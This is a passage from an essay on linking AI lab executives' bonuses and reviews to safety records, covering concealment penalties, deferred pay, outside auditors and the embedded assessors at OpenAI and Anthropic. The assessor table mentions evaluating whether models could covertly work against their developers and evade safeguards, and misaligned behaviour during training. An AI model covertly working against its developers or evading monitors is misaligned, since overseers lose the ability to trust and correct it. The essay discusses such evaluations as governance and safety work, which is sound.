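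A company can also do well on every measure while its staff avoid mentioning a danger they all know about. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that governance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while they complied with formal procedures. The board should therefore let staff report anonymously which risks the scorecard misses. It should also select a few of the executive's decisions itself and examine them, which takes time but is hard for her to prepare for.

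### When the leader lacks authority

A head of safety who can't hire anyone or stop a training run shouldn't lose money because someone else refused to fund her monitors. The board could score her only on measures where she controls the budget and can halt the work. If she asks in writing for four more people to review flagged training environments and the chief research officer refuses, the points that depend on that review would move to his scorecard.

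Executives would respond by submitting written requests for everything. To limit this, the board could require an executive to state what each request would cost and what she would give up in return. Her superior could still refuse the request, but he would then be on record as having accepted the risk.

### A founder or chief executive whom nobody can review

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. A board that has been through this will hesitate to accuse its chief executive of concealing an incident, and the chief executive will know that it is hesitant.

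The penalty for concealment is more credible if the board doesn't have to choose it during a crisis. The chief executive's contract could state the penalty and let an outsider establish the facts. A fixed rule will sometimes be unfair, because nobody can foresee every case, but a board with discretion would probably forgive the chief executive every time.

A pay cut may also be the wrong penalty for an executive who is already rich. The board could instead limit the executive's authority, for example by requiring its safety committee to approve every training run for the next six months. This could delay a release, which can easily hurt a chief executive more than losing a bonus. OpenAI's safety committee already has some power of this kind. Not For Private Gain quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions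 and had met no resistance.

A founder who controls most of the votes can replace the directors, so only a promise to someone outside the company would bind him. OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. A state, a large investor or an insurer could ask for a safety-linked review in a similar deal, but it would need to have something the founder wants, which is rarely the case.

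### Leaders who leave before harm appears

The $2 million outstanding should stay at risk after the research lead resigns, and the board should recalculate her old scores as new facts emerge. Four years would comfortably cover the incidents discovered after a delay in 2026, such as Anthropic's, which happened in January and came to light in August. But those are only the incidents people have found, and a flaw in a model's training could take much longer to cause harm.

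Executives value money in four years less than money now, so the company will have to offer more in deferred pay. A competitor could also promise to replace whatever an executive forfeits, which would remove most of the deterrent. Developers could agree not to do this, though any of them might break that agreement in order to hire a star researcher.

New executives need different treatment. For their first six months, the board could charge any older incident they uncover to their predecessor's deferred pay and give them full points for finding it. They would then search hard while they have no mistakes of their own to hide. They would also be tempted to blame their predecessors for new problems, so the board should use the logs to date each incident.

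### Who could do the scoring?

A safety committee of the board has the authority to demand documents without the executives' permission, but it lacks time. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's committee consists entirely of part-time directors, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The restructuring agreements require a second director, in addition to Kolter, to sit only on the nonprofit's board, but as of September OpenAI had not named one. Two recent appointees run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

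Outside auditors would have more time and expertise. The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would suit a safety-linked review well. They would cover how a developer makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Auditors would read governance records, interview staff and give the board a full report, while the public might get a summary.

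The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, but they consider the top two infeasible for now. An auditor today could therefore check most of the scorecard but couldn't guarantee that an executive had hidden nothing, so the board would still depend on staff to speak up.

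Independence is the other difficulty, because the company normally chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms so a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system, although that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

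From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If a developer committed to safety-linked executive reviews in the safety plan it has to publish, the auditor would presumably check that the reviews had taken place.

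### OpenAI's four assessors

Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can see more than a visiting auditor. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms of the 16 November agreements, which the blogger Zvi collected, are narrower than that.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
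| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

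According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Zvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the assessments are happening but says they don't meet Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak,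 one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, and that assessors had access to the company's largest run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and could contact staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had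 refused. Nightingale predicts Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

None of the published terms requires an assessor to examine a leader's conduct. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Yet in September the company had listed a very similar check, whether a team had followed the conditions of its safety case, among its priorities for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because it should cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

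If an engineer wants to tell Apollo about her boss but isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and Infobae reports that formal conversations go on record. These rules protect trade secrets, but they make embedded assessors a poor channel for complaints about executives.

Linking bonuses to the assessors' findings could reduce their access. A research executive who stood to lose money from Apollo's report would have another reason to keep its scope narrow. The board, or a committee without research executives on it, should therefore settle disputes about access.

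### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's terms are broader. The company can't veto what the six METR employees working there publish about its risks, incidents or practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions.

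Because METR is free to publish on "practices", it could describe how Anthropic's leaders handled an incident. It isn't clear that any of OpenAI's assessors could do the same. But METR has no announced role in anyone's performance review. It has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on misalignment and automated research, and these concern risks from models rather than the conduct of named executives.

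Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR has near-employee access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, and it compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A regulator appoints bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

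In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but six people could easily verify a five-line scorecard for a dozen executives, if METR wanted the job. METR might not want it, because employees may speak less freely to someone who helps set their boss's bonus.

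### What to publish

The board should at least publish the formula and limits before the year begins, and the scores and any exceptions afterwards. Outsiders could then see whether the board had moved a target, which they couldn't do with Microsoft's security score. OpenAI could publish this information in the annual public report on its progress towards its mission, which its restructuring agreements require. Not For Private Gain has already asked the company to use that report to explain how the safety committee learned of incidents and what it did about them.

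If a company published individual scores, plaintiffs would quote the low ones in court, and leaders who fear public embarrassment would have another reason to call an incident minor. The company could instead publish one score for the whole leadership team and give individual scores only to the board and its auditor, though outsiders would then have to trust that someone had actually lost pay.

OpenAI's principles for assessors give a developer time to fix a problem before the finding is published. This delay is reasonable if attackers could exploit the problem, but a slow repair could keep the finding secret until after bonuses are paid. The board could withhold the part of the bonus that depends on a finding until the company publishes it, which would give the executive a reason to fix the problem quickly.
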